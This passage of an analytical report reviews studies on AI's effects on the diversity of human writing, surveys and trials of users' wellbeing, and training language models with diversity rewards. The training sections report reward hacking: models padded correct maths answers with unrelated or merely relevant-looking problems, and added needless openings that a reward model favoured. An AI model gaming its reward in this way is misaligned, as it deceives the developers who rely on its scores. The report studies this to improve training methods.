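Although WildChat contains hundreds of thousands of conversations, it provides only three observations of a version change. If the trend in diversity were equally likely to bend up or down, it would bend down on all three dates one time in eight. The p-values suggest stronger evidence than that, but they depend on assumptions about how much the trend would have varied without a version change. Running the same test on many dates without a version change would show how often it finds a significant bend anyway. Two of the versions also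 have the same January date in their names. If the website adopted them at about the same time, a single outside event could have caused both bends.

Even if the switches did cause the bends, the feedback loop might not be the reason. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse others or write in a different tone, and any of these can change what people ask about. To isolate the effect of learning from newer human data, a researcher would need to compare two new versions that differ only in that respect. Three switches on one website are enough to make the feedback loop worth testing as a hypothesis, but not to distinguish it from the other explanations.

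### What the average similarity of texts measures

Researchers often score diversity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts. Ideally, texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaging it over all pairs of texts gives a score for how alike the texts are:

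H = (sum of xᵢ · xⱼ over all pairs i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)) = (s · s − n) / (n(n − 1))

Here xᵢ is the embedding of text i, scaled to length 1, and s is the sum of all n embeddings. The second form gives exactly the same H with much less computation, because it requires adding up the n embeddings instead of comparing every pair.

The second form also shows that when n is large, H is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding, so anything all the embeddings have in common raises it, even if it is unrelated to meaning. This matters most for DeBERTa, a language model that was not trained to compare texts. Two random Reddit comments have an average cosine of 0.924 under DeBERTa, compared with 0.111 under mpnet, which was. If every embedding had a component of 0.96 in some shared direction and the texts were otherwise unrelated, H would be 0.96², or about 0.92. Raising the shared component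 to 0.97 would raise H to 0.94 without making the texts' content any more alike.

Liu and Shu show how this weakness produced a false result in an earlier study by Liu, which covered two political forums on Reddit, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, from 2019 to 2025. The study found that comments by right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives became more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, with H rising 0.0081 above its earlier trend. Comments by left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal changed much less.

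The right-leaning users had also been writing shorter comments. Their average comment shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. To test the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut them to different lengths. Under DeBERTa, H was 0.904 when they kept only the first ten words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150, a difference of 0.064, which is eight times the reported break. So H fell as comments got shorter and levelled off when their length did. The original analysis had projected the earlier fall into the following years, and the gap between that projection and the steady values of H looked like a sudden rise in similarity.

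Liu and Shu then replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month. This placebo removed any link to who wrote the comments, when, or about what. In their sample, the difference between the two groups after December 2022 was 0.0089, and the placebo produced a difference of 0.0072, or 81 percent as much. In a separate simulation, they drew every comment from a single pool and varied only the length, which reproduced 78 percent of the difference.

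Even without any change in length, this kind of analysis produced false positives in 10 to 15 percent of simulations with no effect, at a significance threshold of 5 percent. There were only 84 monthly observations, and the method did not allow enough for serial correlation between them. Liu and Shu conclude that a p-value of about 0.02 from this design is weak evidence even with a sound measure.

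The same problem appeared on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, though the texts there were getting longer. On two of its technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, H rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. The average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. The length placebo rose more than H, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. Anyone who looked only at H would have concluded that ChatGPT had made the answers more alike.

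### What remains after correcting for length

Liu and Shu correct for length by sorting comments into five length groups, calculating H within each group, and averaging the results. On Reddit, this reduced the difference between right- and left-leaning users from 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly series to 1.09 under DeBERTa, which is no longer significant (p = 0.26). When they applied mpnet to all 6.06 million comments, the difference was 0.00.

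This shows that the conservative forum did not change more than the liberal one, but both might have changed, because comparing them cancels out any effect they share, including one from ChatGPT. When Liu and Shu estimated the earlier trend from 2021 and 2022 only, similarity after 2022 rose above that trend in both forums, among left- and right-leaning users alike, by 2.1 to 3.2 standard deviations. An equal effect of ChatGPT on everyone would produce roughly this pattern, but so could anything else that affected everyone. From month to month, similarity moved together within each forum and much less between them, which suggests that at least the shorter-term changes had causes specific to each forum.

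The corrected data show a clear change, but it came before ChatGPT. Between 2019 and 2022, the average distance between the centres of the left- and right-leaning comments fell from 14.5 to 1.8 thousandths in r/AskConservatives and from 8.0 to 2.5 in r/AskALiberal. After that it stayed flat in r/AskConservatives and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal. Liu and Shu don't know why the two camps converged, and they chose the corrected measure after finding the problem with the original one, so they present these results only as descriptions of the two forums.

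Correcting for length does not remove the effect of news events. In the weeks around 30 major political events, comments in both forums became much more alike and then returned to normal. This rise disappeared once Liu and Shu removed the week's dominant topic, which suggests that people were writing about the same event but not in a more similar way. The largest jump in r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023, well after ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would include it in the AI era.

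A common way to remove what all embeddings share is to subtract their average and then rescale each one to a length of 1, but this can create new problems. Liu and Shu tried it on Doshi and Hauser's stories. The stories written with one AI idea were more alike under all three embedding models before the correction, but appeared less alike under all three afterwards, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left them with short embeddings, and rescaling these magnified small differences between the stories. Measuring each story's squared distance from the centre of its own group avoids the rescaling, and it recovered the original effect.

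The experiment's result therefore holds up better than the Reddit study's. Its writers were randomly assigned, so differences in length between the groups were more likely caused by the AI ideas than by some outside change. The AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer, but an effect of 0.21 standard deviations remained under DeBERTa after adjusting for length (p = 0.06). Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure how alike texts are. They judged 6 of the 12 that compared texts over time to be at medium or higher risk of a length artefact, against 4 of the other 19. These judgments are about methods, and a study at risk may still have reached the right conclusion.

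### Forty-four years of conference papers

A longer record makes it easier to tell a new change from an old trend. Kosch and colleagues analysed 14,262 papers, totalling 115.5 million words, from every CHI conference between 1982 and 2026. CHI is the largest conference on human–computer interaction. They compared the papers from 2021 to 2023 with those from 2024 to 2026, the first whose authors could have used widely available models.

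Their main result is that the papers did not become more uniform. A length-adjusted index of how long a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat rose by 18.9 percent, and variation in sentence length stayed the same. But both measures describe variety within a paper, not between papers.

The most direct measure of similarity between papers is less reassuring. Kosch and colleagues calculated the share of four-word phrases in a sample of 25 papers that appeared in at least two of them. The average share was 0.39 percent from 2009 to 2020, between 0.42 and 0.45 percent in every year from 2021 to 2025, and 0.39 percent again in 2026. The rise was small and began three conferences before authors could have used widely available language models. The fall in 2026 came when use of the models was probably most common. Language models are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but they could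 have contributed between 2024 and 2025.

This measure had artefacts too. In an early version of the analysis, many of the most common phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for that year but in only 6 percent of papers in 2019. The number of papers sampled also varied from year to year, and phrases are more likely to be shared in a larger sample. Each problem produced a false decline in shared phrasing until Kosch and colleagues corrected it.

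The papers did change in other ways. A statistical model using function words such as "of" and "while", which have little to do with a paper's subject, could distinguish quite well between papers from before and after 2024. It did much worse when Kosch and colleagues tried the same split at 2014. Words associated with AI writing also spread, though not always for long. "Delve" became about nine times as common between 2022 and 2024 but was back to its old level by 2026. Of 17 such words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at twice their old level two years later. A score based on a fixed list of these words would therefore have shown AI influence fading, even if just as many authors were using models.

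Over the same period, CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit, grew rapidly and published much more about AI. Kosch and colleagues think language models sped up changes in style that were already under way, but they can't separate the models' effect from the effects of these other changes. They could test for lost diversity more directly by measuring how much each year's papers differ from one another in style, and whether those differences have shrunk.

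### How much the choice of score matters

In each of these datasets, changing how diversity is scored, or which texts and concepts are included, can change the answer.

| Data | One way of scoring | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser's stories | Average cosine: AI-assisted stories more alike | Average subtracted and embeddings rescaled: less alike |
| Reddit forums | Average cosine under DeBERTa: conservatives became more alike relative to liberals | Cosine within length groups: no significant difference |
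| GPT-3.5 conversations in WildChat | Lineage diversity of value-laden concepts: rose | Lineage diversity of all concepts: fell |
| CHI papers | Vocabulary within papers: more varied | Phrases shared between papers: slightly more common until 2025 |

Some of these scores are still better than others. In the first two rows, Liu and Shu found out why the scores disagreed and which one to trust. In the last two, the scores measure different things, so somebody has to decide which kind of diversity matters. For example, even an accurate measure of variety in vocabulary is a poor substitute for a measure of variety in opinions about religion.

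The experiments give fairly good evidence that people who let a model supply their ideas or much of their text produce more similar work. It is not yet known whether this has made whole populations write more alike, and the population studies give no reliable estimate of how large the effect might be.

The errors on Reddit and Stack Exchange arose without anybody trying to influence the score. If a company had used average cosine under DeBERTa to decide which versions of an assistant to release, a version that led people to write shorter comments would have had an advantage, regardless of its effect on the variety of their ideas. Liu and Shu recommend reporting a length placebo next to every result of this kind. It reuses embeddings researchers have already computed, so it requires almost no extra computation.

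## Surveys and follow-up studies of users' wellbeing

Wellbeing, unlike writing, leaves no record that researchers can score afterwards, so they mostly have to ask people how their lives are going. If nobody asked before a new version of an assistant came out, there is no baseline to compare later answers with.

### How surveys measure wellbeing

The simplest measure is a single question about how satisfied someone is with their life, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, instead asks how far people agree with five statements about their lives and adds up the answers. Some of the random error in the separate answers cancels out. If the answers to any two statements have a correlation of r, the reliability of a score built from k statements is

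kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.5, one statement has a reliability of 0.5 and five have a reliability of 0.83.

Other instruments split wellbeing into parts. The psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA model has five: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The usual questionnaire, the PERMA-Profiler, asks three questions about each part and eight more about things like health and loneliness. Separate scores can show a trade-off that a total would hide. If an assistant raised accomplishment by 0.3 points and lowered relationships by 0.3, the average would not change. But someone has to decide how much a loss in relationships matters compared with a gain in accomplishment. Five scores also make a false alarm more likely. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of one, the chance of at least one is 23 percent.

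Any one product has little effect on all of these measures, because health, money and family matter much more to most people than an app does. People also adapt to some changes more than others. German surveys that follow the same people for years show that life satisfaction rises around a wedding and on average drifts back within a few years, while people who lose their jobs recover much less fully. A company that surveyed users a month after a release could therefore mistake a temporary rise in wellbeing for a lasting one.

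Answers also depend on mood, season and what people have just been thinking about. Deaton (2012), in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, studied a daily Gallup poll and found that people rated their lives much lower if the interviewer had first asked them about politics. The order of the questions affected their ratings far more than the worst of the financial crisis did.

The hardest problem is that people's standards can change while the question stays the same. Researchers can check for this by also asking people to rate the life of a fictional person. If ratings of the same fictional life fall by 0.2 points, the scale has probably shifted by about that much. The check works only if people judge the fictional life by the standards they apply to their own.

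### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, ran the largest recent study by an AI company of its own users' wellbeing. *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on 2 December 2026, describes the study as an early attempt at a big question. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. It also had a version of Claude interview them and compared their answers with records of how they used Claude.

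The survey covered life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. El Comercio's *El impacto de la IA en nuestro bienestar no depende del tiempo* traces the last three to self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent, autonomous and connected to others. Anthropic wrote the questions and had not validated them as scales, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic*. About 70 percent of users said their lives were going well or very well. That is close to the figures for the general public, but Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the surveys of the public used different questions and scales.

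HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that active minutes, days of use and number of conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relation to any of the four self-reported scores, and that even the heaviest 1 percent of users showed no sign of lower wellbeing. But that group is only about 22 of the 2,192 people surveyed. If individual answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier examples, the group's average would have to be about 1.2 points below the overall average for the survey to detect the difference reliably.

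The result for the whole sample is more precise, but it still doesn't rule out effects that matter. With 2,192 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.04. A true correlation of −0.04 would mean that someone whose use was one standard deviation above average was 0.08 points less satisfied. That is four times the effect in this report's worked example. Opposite effects could also cancel out, for example if Claude helps some people and harms others, or if lonely people use it more and feel a little better for it.

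People who used AI more intentionally, meaning by choice rather than out of habit, reported higher wellbeing. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report, gives the correlations as 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capabilities and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Some people tend to rate everything highly, and that tendency alone can produce correlations of this size. If it accounts for 20 percent of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, the scores will have a correlation of 0.20. When Anthropic adjusted for this tendency, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships stayed fairly strong, and the other two weakened.

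Anthropic's main finding is that wellbeing was more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used it. The comparison is uneven because the amount of use came from account records, while intentionality came from the same questionnaire as wellbeing. A person's tendency to give high or low ratings can therefore inflate the correlation between intentionality and wellbeing, but not the one between amount of use and wellbeing. The intentionality and wellbeing questions also overlap. Someone who says they rely on their own judgement when making decisions, which counts towards self-knowledge, is likely to say that their use of AI is a considered choice.

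### The fall in self-rated capability

Between March and September, the average capability score of the 624 people who answered twice fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The other three scores did not change significantly. The fall of 0.09 is equivalent to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is ten times the effect in the worked example. Among people aged 18 to 24, the score fell by 0.27. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) adds that the fall was smaller in each older age group, and that among people aged 35 and over it could be due to chance.

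Agreement fell most for the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Anthropic interprets this as people feeling that their progress was slowing, not that they had lost abilities. The interviews are consistent with either reading. Of the 535 people who discussed their skills, 80 percent named at least one skill that was new or had improved, and 15 percent named one that had got worse. Twenty-five percent of those aged 18 to 24 named a skill that had got worse, compared with 7 percent of those aged 45 and over.

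People who said a skill had got worse did not rate their overall capabilities significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suspects that people now count what they can do with AI among their own capabilities, and Huxiu reports that 69 percent of the descriptions of new skills involved depending on AI. If Anthropic is right, the capability score no longer measures quite what it would have five years ago, and a programmer who could no longer write code unaided might still give the same rating. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so it can't compare the ratings with actual performance.

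Sampling error is unlikely to explain a change this large in 624 people. But with only two waves, the study can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that affected everyone between March and September. Many young people start a course or a job in September. A student returning from a long summer break may feel less sure of gaining new knowledge, and someone in a new job may feel less capable. Both this explanation and a real loss of skills from AI predict the largest fall among the youngest users, so the age pattern doesn't help to choose between them. A third wave the following March would at least compare the same time of year.

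A comparison group would help account for events that affect everybody, but the study had none. Anthropic plans a study of young people that will include some who don't use Claude. Many of them may use ChatGPT or another assistant, in which case the comparison would show the effect of Claude rather than of AI. Young people who avoid AI altogether are probably unusual in other ways.

Only 28 percent of the original participants answered the second survey. The averages compare the same 624 people, so the fall in capability scores can't be due to different people answering, but it may not hold for the original sample. If the scores of the 1,568 people who dropped out had risen by an average of 0.04 points, there would have been no fall overall. Diario TI notes that people who cut back on Claude were more likely to drop out. Some of them may have cut back because using it was going badly, and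 the study has the least information about these people. The original sample was also weighted towards heavy and paying users, and Anthropic paid people to take part.

Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. If anything, people who used it more came to feel slightly more capable, though this result was not statistically significant after the study's strictest correction. These findings are evidence against the idea that each extra hour with Claude makes people feel less capable, but they reveal little about effects that reach everyone. Someone might feel less capable because colleagues now produce more with AI, or because models have become better at the work they trained for. Such effects would be similar for light and heavy users, so comparing the two groups would not reveal them.

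### A different assistant in September

Claude also changed during the study. In spring, 8 percent of women's conversations and 2.6 percent of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies. By September the figures were 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Huxiu and HuffPost Greece report these numbers, but both took them from Anthropic. The company credits its work on reducing sycophancy for part of the fall. Some of the fall may have come from changes in what people talked about, since that clearly affects the rate. The spring gap between women and men, calculated per user, shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3 when Anthropic adjusted for the type of conversation.

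The second survey measured people who had been using a less flattering assistant. This might have lowered their confidence in their own abilities, but not necessarily their wellbeing, since some of that confidence may have been unjustified. As a rough test, Anthropic could check whether women's scores fell more than men's, because the rate of sycophantic replies fell 7 points for women and only 2.1 for men.

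In the March data, people who rated their capabilities higher had received fewer sycophantic replies. A developer who took that correlation as cause and effect would have predicted that less sycophancy in the new versions would raise capability scores. Sycophancy did fall, but so did the scores. Other causes may have outweighed a real benefit, or capable people may simply use Claude for work that gives it less occasion to flatter them.

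### Trials that assign people at random

Random assignment removes most of these problems. In 2025, MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a pre-registered trial, meaning that the researchers had committed to their plan in advance. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the researchers measured their loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

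For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups of about 109. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At first, people using a voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence.

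The trial's most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent. The researchers didn't randomize how much people used it, so this result is as open to doubt as a survey's. Lonely people may have talked to it for longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. In a companion study, OpenAI combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions with surveys of users. The number of interactions makes the study's descriptions of use precise, but the links it found between use and how people felt are still correlations.

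In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted with it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75 percent of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their wellbeing was no better than the control group's.

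People may therefore find advice convincing and act on it without benefiting, so whether users follow advice may be a poor proxy for their wellbeing. However, the trial could have missed a small benefit, and a single conversation is a much weaker treatment than months of regular use.

Neither of these trials had a group without AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, the difference in loneliness was −0.16 (p = 0.02).

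Those p-values imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 and −0.29 to −0.03, so the apparent growth of the effect may be noise. Results that only just reach significance also tend to overstate the true effect, because estimates inflated by chance are more likely to reach significance. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel better. But they gave a specific and plausible explanation, that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Productivity was the most common use for 84.4 percent of participants, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on people treating a chatbot as a friend.

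In Anthropic's interviews about relationships, only 7 percent of 578 people said they had started turning to AI instead of asking others for help, and 48 percent said AI had not changed their relationships. The two studies covered different products, but both could be right, because someone who stops asking a colleague small questions may not notice that they talk less. An experiment can detect such a change even if no participant would have mentioned it in an interview.

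The experiment also shows only what happens when one person gives up AI while almost everyone around them keeps it. The people whom participants asked for help gave up some of their time, and may have enjoyed the company or resented the interruption. If a whole office stopped using AI, its members might socialize even more, or all be too busy to help.

### What each design offers a developer

These studies measured different outcomes, so the table compares them by the smallest effect each would have been able to detect, with its sample size, on a ten-point life satisfaction question. The calculations assume 80 percent power, a standard deviation of 2 points, and a correlation of 0.6 between a person's first and later answers.

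| Design | Time needed | Smallest detectable effect | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's repeated survey (624 people) | Six months | 0.20 points | All the versions people used in between, plus everything else that changed |
| OpenAI and MIT trial (about 327 people per mode) | Four weeks | 0.35 points | Text or voice in the ChatGPT of those weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues (2,302 people, if split evenly) | Two to three weeks | 0.19 points | One conversation with GPT‑4o |
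| Zhao and colleagues (625 people) | Two weeks, with a follow-up two weeks later | 0.36 points | Stopping AI use, whatever the version |

A four-week trial comparing a new version with the old one is the best fit for a company that releases a version every two months, because it would give a result about each version before its release. Suppose the company ran this trial with 327 people per version and blocked any new version that significantly lowered life satisfaction. If a version lowered it by 0.1 points, which could mean that one user in ten lost a whole point, the company would block that version only about 12 percent of the time.

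A larger trial could detect an effect of 0.02 points if about 100,000 people per version completed it and the company adjusted for their earlier answers. At Anthropic's retention rate of 28 percent, the company would have to enrol more than 350,000 people per version. A large AI company could recruit that many, but if one version led more of its unhappy users to drop out, the comparison would be biased however many enrolled. A four-week trial would also miss most of an effect that takes six months to reach half its full size.

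Conversation ratings arrive much faster, but they can be wrong about the cases that matter. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that people at first rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude positively. A moderate-sized trial on a narrow outcome such as loneliness may be the most useful compromise, since Zhao and colleagues detected an effect with only 625 people.

Anthropic is now trying to act on one of the correlations it found. According to Diario TI, the company is testing a feature that lets people tell Claude how they want to use it, to see whether this makes their use more intentional. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI. If so, self-knowledge produces intentional use, and a feature that raised the intentionality score might not improve wellbeing. Anthropic could test this by giving the feature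 to a random half of users and surveying both halves about their lives as well as their use of AI.

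## Training experiments with diversity scores

A developer can compute a diversity score from a few responses almost instantly, without a survey. Several research groups have trained language models on these scores, mostly to counteract the loss of variety that ordinary reinforcement learning causes.

### How a diversity reward works

For each prompt, the training program samples several responses from the model and converts each one into an embedding. Responses whose embeddings are far from the others earn a bonus on top of their reward for quality. The program compares each response only with the few others sampled for the same prompt.

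The simplest bonus is the average distance between responses, with distance defined as one minus the cosine. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, point out a weakness in it. Suppose four responses form two pairs, nearly identical within each pair but unrelated between pairs. Their average distance is 0.67, against 1 for four unrelated responses, even though they contain only two ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore maximize

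average of [r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, yₖ) + α log det(L)] − β × KL(new model, reference model)

Here r is the quality reward, k is the number of responses per prompt (usually four), and α sets the weight of diversity. L is a table of cosines between the embeddings of every pair of responses. Its determinant, det(L), is the squared volume of the box that the embeddings span. For two responses with cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is 1 for unrelated responses and 0.19 when the cosine is 0.9.

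The determinant of a set with duplicates is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity, which makes training unstable. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of L. Four identical responses then have a determinant of 5, two identical pairs have 9, and four unrelated responses have 16. Each response's bonus is how much the logarithm would fall if that response were removed. A response unrelated to the other three gets 0.69, while one identical to the other three gets 0.22.

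In a small test, researchers asked each model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. A model trained only on quality recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average distance as the bonus, the model recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times, much as the two-cluster argument predicts. With the determinant as the bonus, it named 11 cities, most often Budapest (45 times).

### Correct answers followed by padding

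The clearest case of gaming came from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues first combined the diversity bonus with an outcome reward, which checks only whether the final answer is correct. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly calculated that a girl had 110 coins, then wrote an unrelated multiple-choice question about sums of powers of five and began to solve it.

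The extra text did not lower the outcome reward, which depended only on the answer. Adding random text is also a much easier way to make responses differ than finding a new way to solve the problem. As in the selection formula, the larger source of variation therefore probably accounted for most of the gain.

They then multiplied the diversity bonus by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that only relevant text would earn it. The model responded by adding text that only looked relevant. After correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks came to five hours, it went on to a new problem about Bobby's dog, which was on a diet and needed a two-minute walk for every meal. Like the original question, the new problem mentioned Bobby, minutes and meals. Similarity to the prompt is a proxy for relevance, and the model learned to exploit it as it had the original diversity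 bonus.

Chen and colleagues report that the gaming did not occur when a reward model scored the whole response, so that padding could lower the quality reward. Accuracy on a single attempt was 76.3 percent, against 76.8 percent for ordinary training. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts rose from 87.9 to 91.2 percent, and the share of distinct four-word phrases rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues give examples of the padding but don't say how often it occurred, so it is hard to judge how large the problem was before the change.

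A reward model also offers protection only if quality has enough weight. When they added 0.1 instead of 1 to the diagonal, near-duplicates were penalized much more heavily. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the share of distinct four-word phrases rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. On GSM8K, with double the usual weight on diversity, the same change cut accuracy from 76.7 to 63.5 percent. On tasks like Dolly, the same reward model produces both the training reward and the reported quality scores, so those scores would not reveal padding that the model happens to rate highly.

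### Capping the bonus and paying it only for correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, kept the outcome reward and restricted the bonus instead. They trained models on mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each. An incorrect response earned nothing, and a correct one earned

1 + λ × (diversity score, capped at 0.65)

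With λ at 0.1, the bonus could add at most 0.065 to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. λ was also reduced during training to encourage exploration early and accuracy later.

To test the restriction of the diversity bonus to correct answers, Hu and colleagues tried giving it to all responses or only to incorrect ones. In both cases test accuracy fell severely and responses became extremely long, because long responses received larger diversity bonuses. A length penalty stopped responses from growing longer, but accuracy was still poor. The paper shows these results as curves without giving numbers. The full method averaged 43.1 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7 percent for a similar method with no diversity bonus.

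Rewarding only correct answers matters most on problems the model can't yet solve, because a diversity bonus would otherwise be the easiest reward to get there. This rule alone would not have stopped the padding on GSM8K, since those responses were already correct when the padding began.

The cap also limits the bonus's influence less than it seems to. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses are correct, they differ only in their bonuses, and the division magnifies these differences. Bonuses that range from 0.055 to 0.065 then influence the model about as strongly as a mix of right and wrong answers would. Their influence disappears only if every response reaches the cap.

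Hu and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged whatever its weight. But by their own calculation, a finished response receives a bonus proportional to its diversity, so with a large enough weight and no restrictions, an unusual wrong answer would receive a higher total reward than an ordinary correct one. The practical restrictions are needed to prevent this, and their experiment with giving the bonus to all responses supports that.

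### A quality gate with penalties

For the many prompts that have no single correct answer to check, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a quality gate. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under instructions that assign it a role from "role 1" to "role 6". Each response gets a bonus equal to its distance from the nearest other response, so a near-copy gets almost none even if the rest of the group is varied.

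A response receives this bonus only if a reward model scores it above a threshold that varies by prompt. The threshold is the lowest score among five responses from the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. Separate penalties apply to responses that exceed 512 tokens (word fragments), switch language, or contain formatting faults such as a mention of the role number.

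The table compares versions of the open model Qwen3-8B trained with different rewards. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests, and diversity is the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts. Both columns are for models using the numbered roles.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
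| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Quality gate and penalties, weight 100 | 71.6% | 0.257 |

A diversity of 0.99 means that the responses were almost entirely unrelated to each other, and the low accuracy suggests that they were also mostly unrelated to the question. The gate's main advantage is that training did not collapse at a diversity weight of 100, while training on a simple sum of quality and diversity had already collapsed at 10. This matters because a developer rarely knows the right weight in advance. But the gate improved on the best simple sum by only 3.6 percentage points of accuracy and 0.05 of diversity, and a simple sum with a weight between 1 and 10 might have narrowed the gap.

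The ablations don't remove the penalties one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports, though, that quality sometimes dropped without the language penalty because the model mixed languages. For another open model, GLM-4-9B, the penalty had to be at least a hundred times larger.

The gate can't block answers that its own reward model scores highly. This reward model favoured long answers, and the GLM model learned to add needless openings such as "As a model". On NoveltyBench, a set of creative prompts, a different reward model scored the GLM model's answers at 4.1 before training and 2.7 after. Removing the openings raised the score only to 3.3. For Qwen3-8B with hidden reasoning on, training raised diversity on the same prompts from 0.26 to 0.80 but lowered quality from 4.9 to 3.4. With hidden reasoning off, quality rose from 4.6 to 5.5. The gate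 can therefore work well, but a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know whether it has.

Even responses that pass may differ mainly in surface details. When asked for a rum cocktail, the original Qwen model suggested a piña colada three times and a margarita, usually a tequila drink, three times. The trained model gave six different names, among them "The Midnight Mallard" and "Phantom of the Caribbean", and presented one drink in the voice of a fictional archivist. But all six recipes combine rum, lime juice and something sweet.

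### Scoring words or meanings

A diversity score can count shared words or compare meanings. Counting words takes little compute, but it can score two responses as different when they express the same idea in different words. Chen and colleagues chose embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning, to avoid this problem. Their training also made the wording more varied, raising the share of distinct four-word phrases on Dolly from 0.64 to 0.69.

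They compared their embedding reward with a method that rewards uncertainty about the next word. Rewarding uncertainty produced more varied wording on Dolly (0.75) but a lower quality score (4.71, against 5.92 for the embedding reward). On GSM8K the two performed about equally well. This is only indirect evidence about word-overlap scores, because rewarding uncertainty is not quite the same as rewarding low word overlap.

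Hu and colleagues compared a bonus based on word overlap with one based on the share of a response's formulas that appeared in no other response. The formula bonus should come closer to measuring whether responses solve a problem in different ways.

| Bonus | Six mathematics tests | Three tests in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Word overlap | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| Formulas | 43.0 | 56.5 |
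| Both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Neither bonus was clearly better. Hu and colleagues scored four trained models on word overlap, formulas and two kinds of embedding similarity, and all four measures ranked the models in the same order. They take this as evidence that the scores that need little computation capture meaning. But four models is a small sample, and wording probably tracks method more closely in mathematics than in essays. The model with the most varied output was also the least accurate, and it had received no diversity bonus.

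Extra text raised the embedding score on GSM8K, and it raised the word-based score when Hu and colleagues rewarded incorrect responses. Length can also bias a score the other way, since the length artefact in average cosine under DeBERTa would favour shorter texts. In these experiments, the rules about quality made more difference than whether the score measured words or meanings.

### Variety across users

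Even if all the defences work and a model's responses really do become more varied, society may still be less varied than it would be without the assistant.

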